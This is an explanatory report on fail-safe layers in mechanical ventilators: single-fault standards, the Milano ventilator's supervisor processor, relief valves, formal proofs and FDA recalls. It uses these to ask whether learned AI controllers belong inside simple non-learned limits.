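# Fail-safe layers in ventilators, and whether learned controllers should run inside simple non-learned limits

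## What does a ventilator do, and what does "no single failure may endanger the patient" mean?

A ventilator moves breathing gas into and out of the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe, or cannot breathe enough. Intensive care units use ventilators for patients whose lungs are failing, anaesthetists use them during surgery, and some people with weak breathing muscles use one at home. A healthy person draws air in by widening the chest, which lowers the pressure in the lungs below that of the room. Almost all modern ventilators instead use positive pressure. A turbine or a supply of compressed gas raises the pressure at the patient's end of the breathing tube above the pressure in the lungs, and gas flows in. To end the breath, the ventilator opens an outlet valve, and the stretched lungs and chest wall recoil and push the gas out.

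A ventilator can hurt a patient by pushing too hard or by delivering too little air. Pushing too hard can overstretch the lungs and injure them, which doctors call ventilator-induced lung injury. In experimental acute respiratory distress syndrome, an inflammation that stiffens the lungs, *Elastic power but not driving power is the key promoter* traced this injury chiefly to elastic power, the energy per minute that goes into stretching the lungs and holding them open. With too little air, oxygen in the blood falls and carbon dioxide builds up, which can cause brain damage or death within minutes. Stiffer lungs need more pressure for a sufficient breath, so the range of safe settings may be narrow for a very sick patient.

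### The pressure equation and the reference lung

One equation connects the pressure to the movement of gas. Keller, Seam and Lee (2026), in *How I Teach Mechanical Ventilator Waveform Analysis*, derive it for trainee doctors from two balloons joined by a tube. Gas flows from the balloon at higher pressure to the one at lower pressure, and the difference between them equals the flow times the resistance of the tube. Now let one balloon be the ventilator and the other the lungs. The pressure in the lungs depends on how much gas has gone in, on how stiff they are, and on the pressure they started from. Put together, this gives:

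airway pressure = PEEP + resistance × flow + volume / compliance

Airway pressure is the gas pressure at the patient's end of the breathing tube, measured in centimetres of water (cmH2O); one atmosphere is roughly 1,000 cmH2O. PEEP, positive end-expiratory pressure, is the pressure kept in the lungs at the end of a breath out, which helps stop them from collapsing. Compliance is the volume a lung takes in per unit of pressure, in mL per cmH2O, so a stiff lung has low compliance. Volume means the volume above what the lungs already hold at rest at that PEEP, because measuring from an empty lung would count PEEP twice. *Continuous monitoring of endotracheal tube obstructions* spells out this convention.

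Every worked example from here on uses the same imaginary patient, the reference lung, which has a compliance of 20 mL/cmH2O, a resistance of 5 cmH2O per L/s and a PEEP of 5 cmH2O. This lung is stiff compared with those in bench tests. *Accuracy of delivered airway pressure and work of breathing estimation* used a mechanical test lung with a compliance of 60 mL/cmH2O for a normal patient and 30 for a restrictive one.

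Suppose the ventilator delivers an ordinary 400 mL breath at a steady flow over one second. The flow is 0.4 L/s, so the resistance term is 5 × 0.4 = 2 cmH2O while gas is moving. The stretch term, volume divided by compliance, rises from zero to 400 / 20 = 20 cmH2O.

| Moment in the breath | Volume (mL) | PEEP | Resistance × flow | Volume / compliance | Airway pressure (cmH2O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
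| Just before it starts | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Flow begins | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Half a second in | 200 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 17 |
| End of the flow | 400 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 27 |
| Short pause, no flow | 400 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 25 |

The pressure jumps from 5 to 7 because it takes pressure to push gas through the airways, and this extra pressure disappears when the flow stops. After the jump, the pressure climbs steadily as the lung fills. Clinicians call the 27 the peak pressure and the 25 the plateau pressure, and they pause the breath to read the plateau because it gives the pressure in the lungs themselves. In a patient with a tube in the windpipe, resistance rises with flow. According to the formula in *Continuous monitoring of endotracheal tube obstructions*, it is 2.6 times as high at 0.4 L/s as at a very slow flow. With a lung this stiff, though, the stretch term accounts for most of the pressure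 rise regardless of the tube's resistance.

A clinician can fix only part of the equation. In volume control, as Keller and colleagues explain, the clinician sets the volume and flow, and the pressure varies. In pressure control, the clinician sets the pressure, and the volume varies. If fluid floods the reference lung and halves its compliance to 10, the danger under volume control is excessive pressure, because the same 400 mL now needs 40 cmH2O to stretch the lung and the peak rises from 27 to 47. Under pressure control, at a set pressure of 25, the danger is too little volume, because the pressure stays the same and the breath shrinks from 400 mL to 200.

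A fault in the ventilator can act faster than illness. If the inlet valve sticks open at 0.4 L/s while the outlet stays shut, the pressure in the reference lung rises by 20 cmH2O per second. It reaches 47 cmH2O after two seconds and 67 after three, if the lung's compliance stays constant that long. If the turbine stops instead, the lung empties and the ventilator delivers no more breaths.

### What counts as a single fault

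"No single failure may endanger the patient" is engineers' shorthand for a requirement in IEC 60601-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for all electrical medical equipment. Its third edition, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2005), defines a single fault condition as a state in which one means of reducing a risk is defective or one abnormal condition is present. A device is single fault safe if it stays free of unacceptable risk under such conditions throughout its expected service life. IEC has amended this edition twice but not replaced it, and In Compliance's *The IEC 60601 Family of Standards* puts the first nearly complete draft of a fourth edition in late 2028.

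A manufacturer can meet the requirement with one protection or with two. One is enough if its chance of failing is negligible, and IEC gives the example of a suspended weight whose support could carry eight times the load. With two protections, the second must hold when the first fails. In addition, either the first failure must be detected before the second protection fails, or the second must be so reliable that its chance of failing is negligible. A ventilator whose computer regulates the pressure, with a spring-loaded relief valve as backup, can meet the requirement this way, but only while the valve works, and a stuck valve is hard to tell from a working one until it has to open. Designers should therefore assume that an undetected first fault will eventually be followed by a second, as the Johner Institute advises in *Functional safety*, a guide for device manufacturers.

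IEC counts a fault and any fault it causes as a single fault, so the patient must stay safe even if a short circuit burns out both a pump and its alarm. Designers may ignore faults that are remote enough. They treat a fault as a single fault if it is probable enough to matter but rare enough to consider one at a time. A fault that is very likely, or that nobody can predict or detect, counts as part of the device's normal condition, so the device must be safe with that fault present and also with a single fault on top of it.

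The rule forbids only unacceptable risk, so patients may still come to harm. The IEC lets manufacturers decide, under their own policy, which risks they accept. That would make the rule rather weak on its own, but a second layer of standards, each for one kind of device, adds requirements that a laboratory can check.

The standard for critical care ventilators is ISO 80601-2-12:2023, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2023) treats these machines as life-sustaining. The previous edition, from 2020, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued as *Medical Electrical Equipment* (2023), contains the form of the single-failure rule that matters most for a machine run by a computer. One fault must not disable both a control function and the device that protects the patient when that function fails. One fault also must not disable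 a control function together with its monitor or alarm so that the loss goes unnoticed. The current standard for home ventilators, ISO 80601-2-72, contains the same rule. A program that both regulates the pressure and decides when to cut it off would break the rule if one crash could stop both.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A fail-safe system may stop after a fault. An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein, can usually shut down and sound an alarm, because a nurse has time to come before the missing drug does harm. Being stopped is a safe state for the pump, meaning a condition it can enter and stay in for a time without harm. A fail-operational system, such as an airliner's flight controls, must keep working after a fault, perhaps less well, because stopping would itself cause harm.

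A ventilator can be either, depending on the patient's own breathing. If the machine stops while merely assisting a patient who is awake, that patient needs above all an open path to the air. The 2020 text, as reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, requires a protection device that lets the patient breathe unaided when the electrical or gas supply fails. For adult-sized breaths, breathing through the device may require no more than 6 cmH2O of pressure at a flow of 30 litres a minute. The ventilator is therefore fail-safe for this patient. ISO appears to have widened the clause since, changing the subject of its heading from loss of power supply in 2020 to loss of ventilation in the 2023 edition. ISO draws a similar line in the scope of the standard, which excludes any mode of operation meant solely for patients who do not depend on the machine. ISO does not consider the ventilator life-sustaining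 in such a mode.

The open path doesn't help a paralysed patient, who cannot draw air through it. Something else has to deliver the next breath, such as the same machine running on its battery or a nurse with a hand-operated bag. For this patient, the ventilator must be fail-operational. ISO's home ventilator standard, for example, requires the ventilator to keep ventilating if a connection to a control or monitoring unit fails. IEC's draft technical report *Medical electrical equipment* (2025) collects examples of how a device can maintain its essential performance through a single fault. Essential performance means the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk.

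Many patients fall somewhere in between, and the pressure equation gives an idea of where. Suppose the patient with the reference lung is awake when the ventilator stops. To draw in 400 mL in one second, the breathing muscles must supply the 22 cmH2O that the machine had been supplying above PEEP, plus almost 5 more to draw air through the emergency opening if it is as narrow as the 2020 text permits. The total is about 27 cmH2O, whereas a patient with a compliance of 60 and the same resistance would need about 13.5. The patient with the stiffer reference lung can therefore breathe, but with twice the effort and perhaps not for long, so the open valve is safe only for a limited time. Whether it is safe can also change without any change in the ventilator, because a dose of muscle relaxant can leave a patient unable to breathe unaided.

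### Learned controllers and the safety envelope

In an ordinary ventilator, the computer moves the valves according to rules written by people. A learned controller's behaviour comes from training on data instead, and researchers have trained such controllers for ventilators. Engineers can test a learned controller as often as they like, but they generally cannot read through it rule by rule to find out how it will treat a lung unlike any in its data. One response is to leave the controller as it is and run it inside a safety envelope, the set of states or actions that a separate mechanism allows, regardless of what the controller commands or why. For example, if the envelope permits any airway pressure up to 40 cmH2O, the ordinary breath in the reference lung, which peaks at 27 cmH2O, is unaffected. If the controller commands 800 mL at the same flow, the mechanism ends the breath at 660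 mL, where the pressure reaches 40 cmH2O.

That envelope doesn't protect the patient if the controller stops delivering breaths. The airway pressure stays at 5 cmH2O, well inside the limit, while a paralysed patient suffocates. A pressure cap only guards against excessive pressure. Guarding against missing breaths requires a backup that is ready to ventilate the patient in the controller's place, which is much harder to build than a spring and a valve.

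The main question of this report is whether AI control systems, in ventilators and elsewhere, should run inside simple limits that do not depend on the learned part, as a ventilator's computer runs with valves and batteries behind it. The ventilator's method works best on faults that come one at a time and that somebody can find. A learned controller can go wrong on an input that nobody foresaw, even when every component is intact. The IEC intends to include guidance on AI in the fourth edition of its standard, according to In Compliance. The third edition already treats faults that nobody can predict as the normal condition. The comparison with the ventilator depends on whether simple limits still protect people under that assumption, and for which kinds of AI system.

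## Which layers protect the patient when the ventilator's computer fails?

The Mechanical Ventilator Milano is a useful design to study because its makers published descriptions of it before and after certification, and added an important protection between the two versions. In March 2020, when COVID-19 had left hospitals short of ventilators, a team led by the physicist Cristiano Galbiati set out to design one that factories could build quickly from common parts. *Mechanical Ventilator Milano (MVM)* (Galbiati, Abba and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version, and *The novel Mechanical Ventilator Milano for the COVID-19 pandemic* (Abba, Accorsi and colleagues, 2021) describes the one that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised for emergency use in May 2020. Canadian factories then made 6,000 of them at about $10,000 each, roughly a fifth of the usual price.

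### The Milano ventilator, part by part

Compressed oxygen and air from the hospital supply all the force in the Milano, which has no turbine. The computer only opens and closes valves. It opens the inlet valve and closes the outlet valve for a breath in, then does the reverse for a breath out.

The inlet valve opens only when it receives an electric current, so a power failure stops the flow of gas to the patient. The outlet valve is open whenever the ventilator is off. Low-pressure gas from the machine's own supply operates this valve, and a small electric valve turns that gas on and off. In what the designers call the safe position, the inlet is closed and the outlet is open, so no gas goes in and the lungs can empty.

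When the inlet is closed, a patient who can still breathe needs another source of air. The Milano therefore has an anti-asphyxia valve, a one-way check valve that stays shut while the pressure in the tubes is above room pressure. When the patient inhales and pulls the pressure below that level, the valve opens and room air flows in. The patient's breathing muscles supply the energy to open it.

A spring-loaded valve at the end of the outlet path maintains PEEP at 5 to 20 cmH2O. Because the valve is mechanical, it maintains PEEP even if the computer fails, but this makes it harder for the patient to inhale through the check valve. The patient must pull the pressure down from PEEP to below room pressure before any room air enters. For a 400 mL breath in the reference lung, this raises the effort from the 27 cmH2O calculated earlier to about 32 cmH2O, until the remaining pressure leaks away.

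In the first version, a valve on the inlet side protects against excessive pressure. A clinician sets its limit by hand, between 20 and 80 cmH2O. When the pressure exceeds that limit, gas pushes a spring aside and escapes. The setting needs care because a valve left at 20 cmH2O would vent part of every ordinary breath, and the reference lung would receive about 300 mL instead of 400.

When the mains fail, two batteries take over automatically and run the machine for up to two hours. Together they store about 29 watt-hours, so they last that long only if the ventilator draws no more than about 14 watts on average. They power the computer and the valves, but the ventilator still needs a supply of compressed gas.

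Galbiati and colleagues called this first version fail-safe, but it could not put its valves in the safe position when a component failed. Software engineers joined the team once the prototype was ready in April 2020, to prepare it for certification. They discovered the problem while writing down the requirements, as Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned from the Development of a Mechanical Ventilator for COVID-19*. The valves' resting positions do not solve this problem by themselves, because a valve that rests closed will close only when the current stops, and a crashed processor can leave the current on.

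The ventilator built by Abba and colleagues has a supervisor, a small second processor that monitors the main controller, the touchscreen computer and the hardware. The supervisor has its own pressure sensor and data line, so it can still measure pressure if the main data line freezes. If the pressure stays above the maximum for a set time, the supervisor stops ventilation, closes the inlet and opens the outlet. The power supply has two independent 12-volt lines. One feeds the main processor and the sensors, and the other feeds the valves, the supervisor and the touchscreen computer. They report that if either line fails, one processor still runs to sound the alarm and return the machine to a safe state.

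The supervisor is also much simpler than the software it monitors. Bombarda and colleagues count 2,689 lines of code in the supervisor, 14,331 in the controller and 26,027 in the touchscreen program. IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, sorts programs by the harm they could do, from class A (no injury possible) to class C (death or serious injury possible). The team put the supervisor in class C and everything else in class A, which let them concentrate their most demanding checks on about 6% of the code.

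Class A seems a lenient rating for a program that ventilates a paralysed patient. If the controller stops, the supervisor can sound an alarm and open the outlet, but it cannot deliver a breath, so the rating depends on somebody arriving in time to ventilate the patient by hand.

### The least that British regulators would accept

While the Milano team was at work, the British government told manufacturers what an emergency ventilator had to do. The *Specification for Rapidly Manufactured Ventilator System (RMVS)* (2020) covers machines meant to stabilise a patient for a few hours, or for a day at most if nothing better is available. It concedes that full compliance with ISO 80601-2-12, the critical care standard, was unrealistic in the time available. What remains is a fair guide to the protections that doctors and regulators would not give up even in an emergency:

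- The plateau pressure must stay at or below 35 cmH2O by default. A clinician may raise the limit to 70, but only by a deliberate action.
- A mechanical valve must open at 80 cmH2O.
- A ventilator that needs electricity must have a battery that lasts at least 20 minutes.
- If the ventilator has a mode that assists the patient's own breaths, it must switch to timed breaths when the patient stops breathing.
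- Alarms must sound for lost gas, lost electricity, too much or too little pressure, and a wrong volume. Another must sound if someone switches the machine off while it is delivering timed breaths.
- A permanent label, in letters of at least 50 points, must read "Manual Back Up Ventilation Must Be Available".

The specification also includes a blocked-tube test. The tester sets the pressure to 70 cmH2O, or to the machine's maximum if that is lower, then removes the artificial lung and blocks the patient's end of the tubing. The pressure must not exceed 80 cmH2O, and the alarm must sound. This is hard for the controller, because there is no lung to take up the gas and the pressure rises almost at once. The test is weaker for the mechanical valve, because a working controller can hold the pressure at 70 and the machine then passes without the valve opening.

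The 2020 edition of ISO 80601-2-12, reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, instead ties the pressure cap to the high-pressure alarm limit. Even with a single fault, airway pressure may not go more than 20 cmH2O above that limit, and never above 125 cmH2O. With the alarm at 40, the cap is 60, so a spring valve fixed at 80 would not be enough. The manufacturer would need an adjustable valve like the Milano's or an independent electronic cut-off. Within 200 milliseconds, the alarm must respond and the ventilator must act to lower the pressure. Any setting above 60 cmH2O must be confirmed through a deliberate sequence of actions. A manufacturer today would have to check these figures against ISO's 2023 edition.

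Other emergency designs had similar layers. *The HEV Ventilator Proposal* (Buytaert, Abed Abud and colleagues, 2020), from physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also includes a safety valve that opens at 80 cmH2O, plus a valve that connects the patient to room air in a power cut. RespiraWorks' *System Requirements*, written for an open-source ventilator, set a lower pressure limit of 60 cmH2O in any failure and require a battery that lasts an hour. They also allow the emergency air path only a quarter of the resistance that the 2020 ISO text permits. For the reference lung's 400 mL breath, the patient would need about 1 cmH2O of extra effort to breathe through that path, instead of almost 5.

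### How fast the pressure rises

Suppose the inlet valve sticks open while the outlet is closed, and gas flows in at a constant 100 litres a minute. This is a realistic flow, because the *Specification for Rapidly Manufactured Ventilator System (RMVS)* tells designers to plan for peaks that high. It equals 1.67 L/s, about four times the flow in the ordinary breath of the first section. In the reference lung, the pressure equation gives:

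airway pressure = 5 + (5 × 1.67) + (1,667 × time / 20) ≈ 13.3 + 83.3 × time

with time in seconds and pressure in cmH2O.

| Time (s) | Volume added (mL) | Airway pressure (cmH2O) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13 | The flow starts |
| 0.26 | 433 | 35 | The pressure passes the British default limit |
| 0.46 | 767 | 52 | An alarm set at 35 has used up its 200 milliseconds |
| 0.80 | 1,333 | 80 | The mechanical valve opens |

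No one can hear an alarm, work out what is wrong and disconnect a tube in 0.8 seconds, so whatever limits the pressure has to be automatic. In a lung half as compliant, the pressure reaches 80 in 0.4 seconds.

An electronic cut-off can be fast enough. The Milano's controller reads the pressure at the inlet valve 1,000 times a second. In this case, the pressure rises by about 17 cmH2O in 200 milliseconds, just within the 20 cmH2O that the ISO standard allows above the alarm limit. But an electronic cut-off needs a working sensor, processor and power supply, and the fault that caused the overpressure may have disabled one of them. The pressure itself opens a spring valve, so the valve works the same way whether the cause is a jammed valve, a software crash or a bad command from a learned controller.

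The valve must also be wide enough to let the whole 100 litres a minute escape, or the pressure will keep rising. Even then, it limits the pressure but does not end the breath. With the airway held at 80 cmH2O, the reference lung keeps filling until it holds 1,500 mL above its resting volume, nearly four times an ordinary breath. This figure assumes constant compliance, though a real lung's compliance would probably change. The patient cannot breathe out until the supervisor or a nurse opens a path for the gas to leave.

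The valve's 80 cmH2O setting is also far above any pressure a doctor would normally want. Abba and colleagues cite a recommended plateau pressure of no more than 30 cmH2O for patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome. A faulty controller could hold every breath at 60, twice that limit, without ever opening the valve. The valve prevents a catastrophe such as a burst lung, but it doesn't prevent poor treatment at pressures below 80.

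A lower fixed setting could vent air that some patients need. One of the British tests uses a lung with a compliance of 10, a PEEP of 15 and breaths of 500 mL, which takes a plateau pressure of 65 cmH2O. A spring fixed at 40 would vent much of that breath even if the ventilator were working properly. Engineers call this a spurious trip, and here it would leave a very sick patient short of air. A fixed limit that has to suit every patient must be above the pressure the stiffest lung may need, so it is higher than other patients need. An adjustable valve can be set closer to the treatment pressure, but its protection then depends on somebody setting it correctly for each patient.

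The CERN design suggests another approach, which is to limit how much gas can reach the patient. It fills a two-litre container while the patient breathes out, closes the filling valve, and lets the container empty into the lungs. The supply regulator limits the gas to about 200 millibars, or roughly 204 cmH2O. If the valve to the patient sticks open while the filling valve stays closed, a full container can push only about 350 mL into the reference lung, and the pressure settles near 23 cmH2O. The protection fails if both valves stick open, but a single stuck valve can do much less harm than in a machine fed continuously from the hospital's supply.

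### Which layer acts in each fault

The table shows the same reasoning applied to the main faults of the certified Milano. In the last column, "supply gas" means the low-pressure gas that operates the outlet valve.

| Fault | What acts | How soon | What powers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet valve stuck open | The relief valve vents gas, then the supervisor opens the outlet | The relief valve at its set pressure (0.8 s for 80 cmH2O in the case above), the supervisor after a set delay | Gas pressure for the relief valve, electricity and supply gas for the outlet |
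| Main processor dead | The supervisor sounds an alarm and puts the valves in the safe position | When the supervisor detects the failure | Electricity and supply gas |
| Mains power lost | The battery takes over | At once | Stored charge, for up to two hours |
| All power lost | The inlet closes, the outlet opens and the check valve admits room air | The inlet at once, the check valve when the patient inhales | The inlet's spring and the patient's muscles |
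| Gas supply lost | An alarm sounds and the check valve admits room air | When the patient inhales | The patient's muscles |
| Pressure sensor failed | The supervisor uses its own sensor | After a set delay, if the pressure is too high | Electricity and supply gas |

If the inlet valve has jammed open, cutting its current will not close it. The supervisor can help only by opening the outlet valve, so that the gas flows past the patient and out. Having both valves open would be wrong in normal use, but it is the best position available with this fault.

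A sensor that gives wrong readings can be more dangerous than one that gives none. The Milano's controller compares the pressure near the patient with the target and keeps correcting until the two match. If the sensor sticks at a reading below the target, the controller will keep raising the real pressure. The supervisor's separate sensor can reveal the error. Abba and colleagues unplugged the controller's sensor while the machine ran, and report that the breathing values stayed in the safe range and an alarm sounded. Their test used a missing signal, which is fairly easy to detect. A drifting sensor is harder to detect because its readings can still be believable.

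Losing gas disables more of the Milano's protective layers than losing electricity does, because the machine relies entirely on gas pressure to push air into the patient. A ventilator with a turbine can continue with room air. The 2020 ISO text requires a ventilator to keep working normally if one of its high-pressure gas supplies fails. The Milano receives oxygen and air already mixed from an external blender, so it depends mainly on the blender to cope with the loss of one gas. If both gases run out, the battery can still power the screen and alarm, but the ventilator cannot deliver a breath.

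A paralysed patient cannot use the check valve, so in most rows of the table the last resort is a nurse with a hand-operated bag. This is why the British specification requires the label. The usual kind of bag springs back into shape after each squeeze and refills with room air, so it needs no electricity or compressed gas. At the specification's default rate of 20 breaths a minute, a nurse would squeeze it every three seconds. For the reference lung, each squeeze would have to reach roughly 27 cmH2O, which the nurse would judge largely by feel unless the bag has a pressure gauge.

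The bag is slower than a spring because someone has to hear the alarm, reach the bed and connect it. A patient can usually survive that delay, since missed breaths take minutes to cause harm, whereas a stuck inlet causes harm in less than a second. This layer therefore depends on staffing as much as on equipment. It is available in an intensive care unit with a nurse near every bed, but may not be available to a patient asleep at home.

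Some faults leave no good option. RespiraWorks lists as undecided whether its machine should reduce ventilation when critical parts overheat. Reducing it could leave the patient with too little air, but continuing unchanged could destroy the machine the patient depends on to breathe. A nurse can resolve this by ventilating the patient by hand with a bag, which allows the machine to stop.

### What mathematical proofs established about the valves

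Opening and closing two valves in the right order is simple enough that engineers can prove properties of the program that does it. In formal verification, they write a mathematical model of a program and show that every state it can reach has some required property. The Milano team did not do this for the real device because it lacked the time and training, but some of its members tried it afterwards to see whether it would have been feasible. *Developing a Prototype of a Mechanical Ventilator Controller from Requirements to Code* (Bombarda, Gargantini and colleagues, 2021) describes their attempt, which used ASMETA, a set of tools that checks such models and turns them into working code.

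They built the model in four stages, starting with the main operating modes and adding detail at each later stage. At the second stage, they proved that the valves are never both open or both closed, which they regard as a guarantee that the patient cannot choke. They also proved that the inlet valve is closed and the outlet valve is open whenever ventilation is off, which they regard as a guarantee that the system is fail-safe.

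The first property no longer held in the third stage, which added pauses. A doctor can pause the ventilator at the end of a breath to measure the pressure in the lungs, and this deliberately closes both valves. Bombarda and colleagues replaced the property with one meant to confirm that both valves are closed only during a pause. As printed, the new property requires that when both valves are closed, either the ventilator is not in an active breathing phase or it is not in an idle state such as start-up. A ventilator cannot be breathing and idle at once, so this is true whatever the valves do. The "or" should have been an "and". The model may well behave as intended, but checking the printed formula could not show whether it does.

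In the first Milano design, a pause keeps the valves closed for as long as the doctor holds down the button. The 2020 ISO text limits a pause to 40 seconds after a breath in and 60 seconds after a breath out. None of the printed properties sets such a limit, so a model that kept the valves closed indefinitely during a pause could satisfy them all.

The proofs also cover only the commands sent to the valves, not the valves' actual positions. If the inlet valve jams open after the controller tells it to close, the model still lists it as closed, and every property still holds in the model while gas keeps flowing into the patient's tube. The model represents pressure only as two yes-or-no signals, one for passing the maximum and one for the sudden drop when a patient starts to inhale. It doesn't include broken sensors or slow valves.

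The team then used the model to generate code and 50 random tests of 50 steps each, which together exercised every instruction in the code. Because the tests came from the same model as the code, they could reveal a faulty translation but not a mistake in the model. Each step also advanced the clock by one second, which is longer than the airway pressure takes to rise from 13 to 80 cmH2O in the overpressure case above.

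Three years later, two of the same engineers published *The Mechanical Lung Ventilator Case Study* (Bonfanti and Gargantini, 2024), which sets out about 370 requirements for a simplified version of the Milano ventilator. It was a shared exercise for ABZ 2024, a conference on formal methods, and five teams published models, each using a different technique. One team found requirements that were incomplete or unclear, and another's work led the organisers to clarify the timing of the breathing phases. The original Milano team had discovered the need for a supervisor in much the same way, by writing the requirements down. Finding such gaps may be much of the practical value of formal verification, since a proof shows only that a design meets its stated requirements, which may be wrong or incomplete.

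Bonfanti and Gargantini left out the supervisor to keep the exercise manageable. In their version, the controller itself must detect a severe fault and move the valves to the safe position, so this protection is lost if the controller crashes. The five teams worked on a machine without the supervisor, the only program that the certified Milano's designers had placed in the highest safety class.

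## How do the protective layers themselves fail?

The supervisor, batteries and valves that back up a ventilator's computer can also break. Most of the public evidence on how they break comes from recalls. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes notices of dangerous faults and grades them. Most of the recalls below are Class I, the grade for faults that may cause serious injury or death. A recalled ventilator often stays at the bedside while the manufacturer repairs it or rewrites its instructions, because a patient who depends on a ventilator is usually better off with one that has a rare fault than with none.

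### One event that disables two layers

The V60, a hospital ventilator from Philips Respironics, has a separate controller for its backup alarm. According to the FDA's *Philips Respironics Recalls All V60 and V60 Plus Ventilators for Power Issue* (2022), a power fluctuation inside the machine can reboot that controller, and the reboot can shut down the whole ventilator without any alarm. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several protections at once. The 2020 ISO text forbids any single fault from both stopping ventilation and silencing the alarm. The recall began in March 2022 and covered 56,671 devices in the US, some sold as early as 2009. By mid-April, the FDA had reports of four injuries and one death, although Philips intends the V60 for patients who can breathe on their own.

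Philips told hospitals to keep the ventilators in service and add external safeguards: a link to the nurse-call system, an oxygen monitor, a pulse oximeter (a sensor that measures oxygen in the patient's blood) and a second means of ventilation within reach. A pulse oximeter doesn't run on the V60's internal power, so the fluctuation can't silence it. In late April, Philips asked hospitals without these safeguards to consider whether to keep using the ventilators.

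A manufacturing mistake can also be the common cause. Philips built some V60 ventilators with expired adhesive. If the adhesive fails, a bracket can come loose and damage the capacitors, which store electric charge. The ventilator may then stop, with or without an alarm, according to the FDA's *Philips Respironics Recalls Certain V60 and V60 Plus Ventilators*. MedTech Dive reported 1,511 affected devices, all distributed within two weeks, and Mathias (2022), in *FDA*, found no reports of injury.

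Repairs can also cause protective layers to fail. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall VOCSN MultiFunction Ventilators* (2025) concerns 30 Ventec Life Systems machines that came back from servicing with incorrect parts. With one type of breathing circuit, these parts could reduce the volume of each breath and make the volume monitor inaccurate, so the monitor might not show that the breaths were too small.

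A little arithmetic shows how much shared causes matter. Suppose that a main layer and its backup each fail once in every 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion that calls on the layer. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together in 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 of cases, or once in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both:

shared failures: 0.05 × 1/1,000 = 50 in a million

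independent failures: (0.95 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 0.9 in a million

Together, that makes about 51 double failures in a million. The shared cause accounts for 98% of them, but only 5% of each layer's own failures. A third layer with the same weakness would lower the total only to 50, whereas halving the shared portion would lower it to 26. After the second layer, designers therefore gain more by removing shared causes than by adding copies. The 5% is only an illustration, and a learned monitor might share far more of its failures with the controller it checks if both were trained on the same data.

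It is difficult to show that two layers are independent. Medtronic (2025) recalled its Newport HT70 ventilators because of two capacitors on the same circuit board. If one fails, the ventilator can shut down, and if the other fails, the shutdown alarm may not sound properly. In its letter to hospitals, *Urgent Medical Device Recall*, the company argues that the two failures have distinct causes and that nobody has found both on one board. It had received 63 reports, including two serious injuries and one death. MedTech Dive counted 4,842 affected ventilators worldwide.

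The absence of double failures is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. Suppose the reports divide evenly, with about 31 boards for each capacitor. If the failures were independent, the expected number of boards with both would be about 0.2. If 5% of the failures had a shared cause, the expected number would be about 1.7, and there would still be about a one-in-six chance of seeing none. Medtronic may well be right about the causes, but its record so far could not rule out a shared cause of that size.

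### Faults that stay hidden until an emergency

The second capacitor on the Newport board can fail unnoticed, because a ventilator with a broken shutdown alarm works normally until it shuts down. This is a latent failure, a fault in a protection that stays hidden until the protection is needed. Backup batteries are prone to latent failures because a ventilator on mains power runs just as well with a worn-out battery.

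In April 2022, GE Healthcare warned hospitals that backup batteries in three of its ventilator models could fail early. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Engstrom Carestation, Engstrm PRO, CARESCAPE R860* (2022) covers 88,379 replacement batteries worldwide. GE Healthcare's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* adds that the alarm for remaining battery time could be inaccurate, so the ventilator might stop while staff believed they had minutes left. MedTech Dive (2022) reported 1,553 complaints by late June, but GE knew of no injuries. One likely reason is that the fault matters only away from mains power, and a nurse or doctor is normally beside the patient during a transfer between wards.

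Storage can also make a backup battery fail. In an October 2020 recall of V60 batteries, the FDA said the batteries could fail if they were drained too far or if the ventilator was stored unplugged for a long time. Spare ventilators that a hospital keeps unplugged for emergencies may therefore have failed batteries when they are needed.

How long a protective layer's failure stays hidden depends on how often somebody tests the layer. Suppose a hidden fault arises on average once in ten years. It can begin at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. With yearly tests, that is half a year in every ten, or 5% of the time. Now suppose there are 10,000 ventilators whose controllers each develop a dangerous fault once in ten years, which makes 1,000 such faults a year. The last column of the table shows how many of those would occur while the protective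 layer was not working.

| Time between tests | Average time a fault stays hidden | Share of time the layer is dead | Controller faults a year that meet a dead layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | 5% | 50 |
| Three months | 6.5 weeks | 1.25% | 12 or 13 |
| One week | 3.5 days | 0.1% | 1 |
| One day | 12 hours | 0.014% | 1 every seven years |

The time a test takes limits how often a hospital can run it. GE recommends a battery test every three months. Staff charge the ventilator for eight hours, connect it to an artificial lung, unplug it and check that it runs for at least an hour. They must then charge it for another eight hours before the next patient uses it. The test keeps the machine away from patients for at least nine hours. A hospital can manage that four times a year but not every day, so a daily test has to be quick, and probably automatic.

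A test also helps only with the faults it can reveal. If it misses one hidden fault in ten, that fault remains until somebody replaces the part. GE tells hospitals to replace the batteries at least every three years. On that schedule, the missed faults alone would disable the layer about 1.5% of the time, roughly a hundred times the figure for daily testing in the table. A fault can also appear an hour after a successful test. Medtronic advised hospitals to check the Newport's shutdown alarm before use, but warned that the check would not necessarily prevent later failures.

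Some latent faults have an effect only after several other layers have failed. In the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall VOCSNPro* (2026), damage to a small battery could keep the backup alarm from sounding after mains power had failed and the other power sources had run out. Little in ordinary use would have drawn attention to that battery. The recall, from May 2026, covers one ventilator in Utah, and the FDA put it in the less serious Class II.

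A working layer can also act too late. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Philips Respironics Trilogy EV300* (2026) concerns an obstruction alarm that could take up to four breaths to sound, longer than the standards allow, because of Philips's software design. At 20 breaths a minute, four breaths last 12 seconds, long enough for the pressure to become dangerous. If gas could enter the reference lung but not leave it, four breaths of 400 mL would raise the pressure from 5 to 85 cmH2O, unless another limit stopped the breaths first.

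### Protections that act when nothing is wrong

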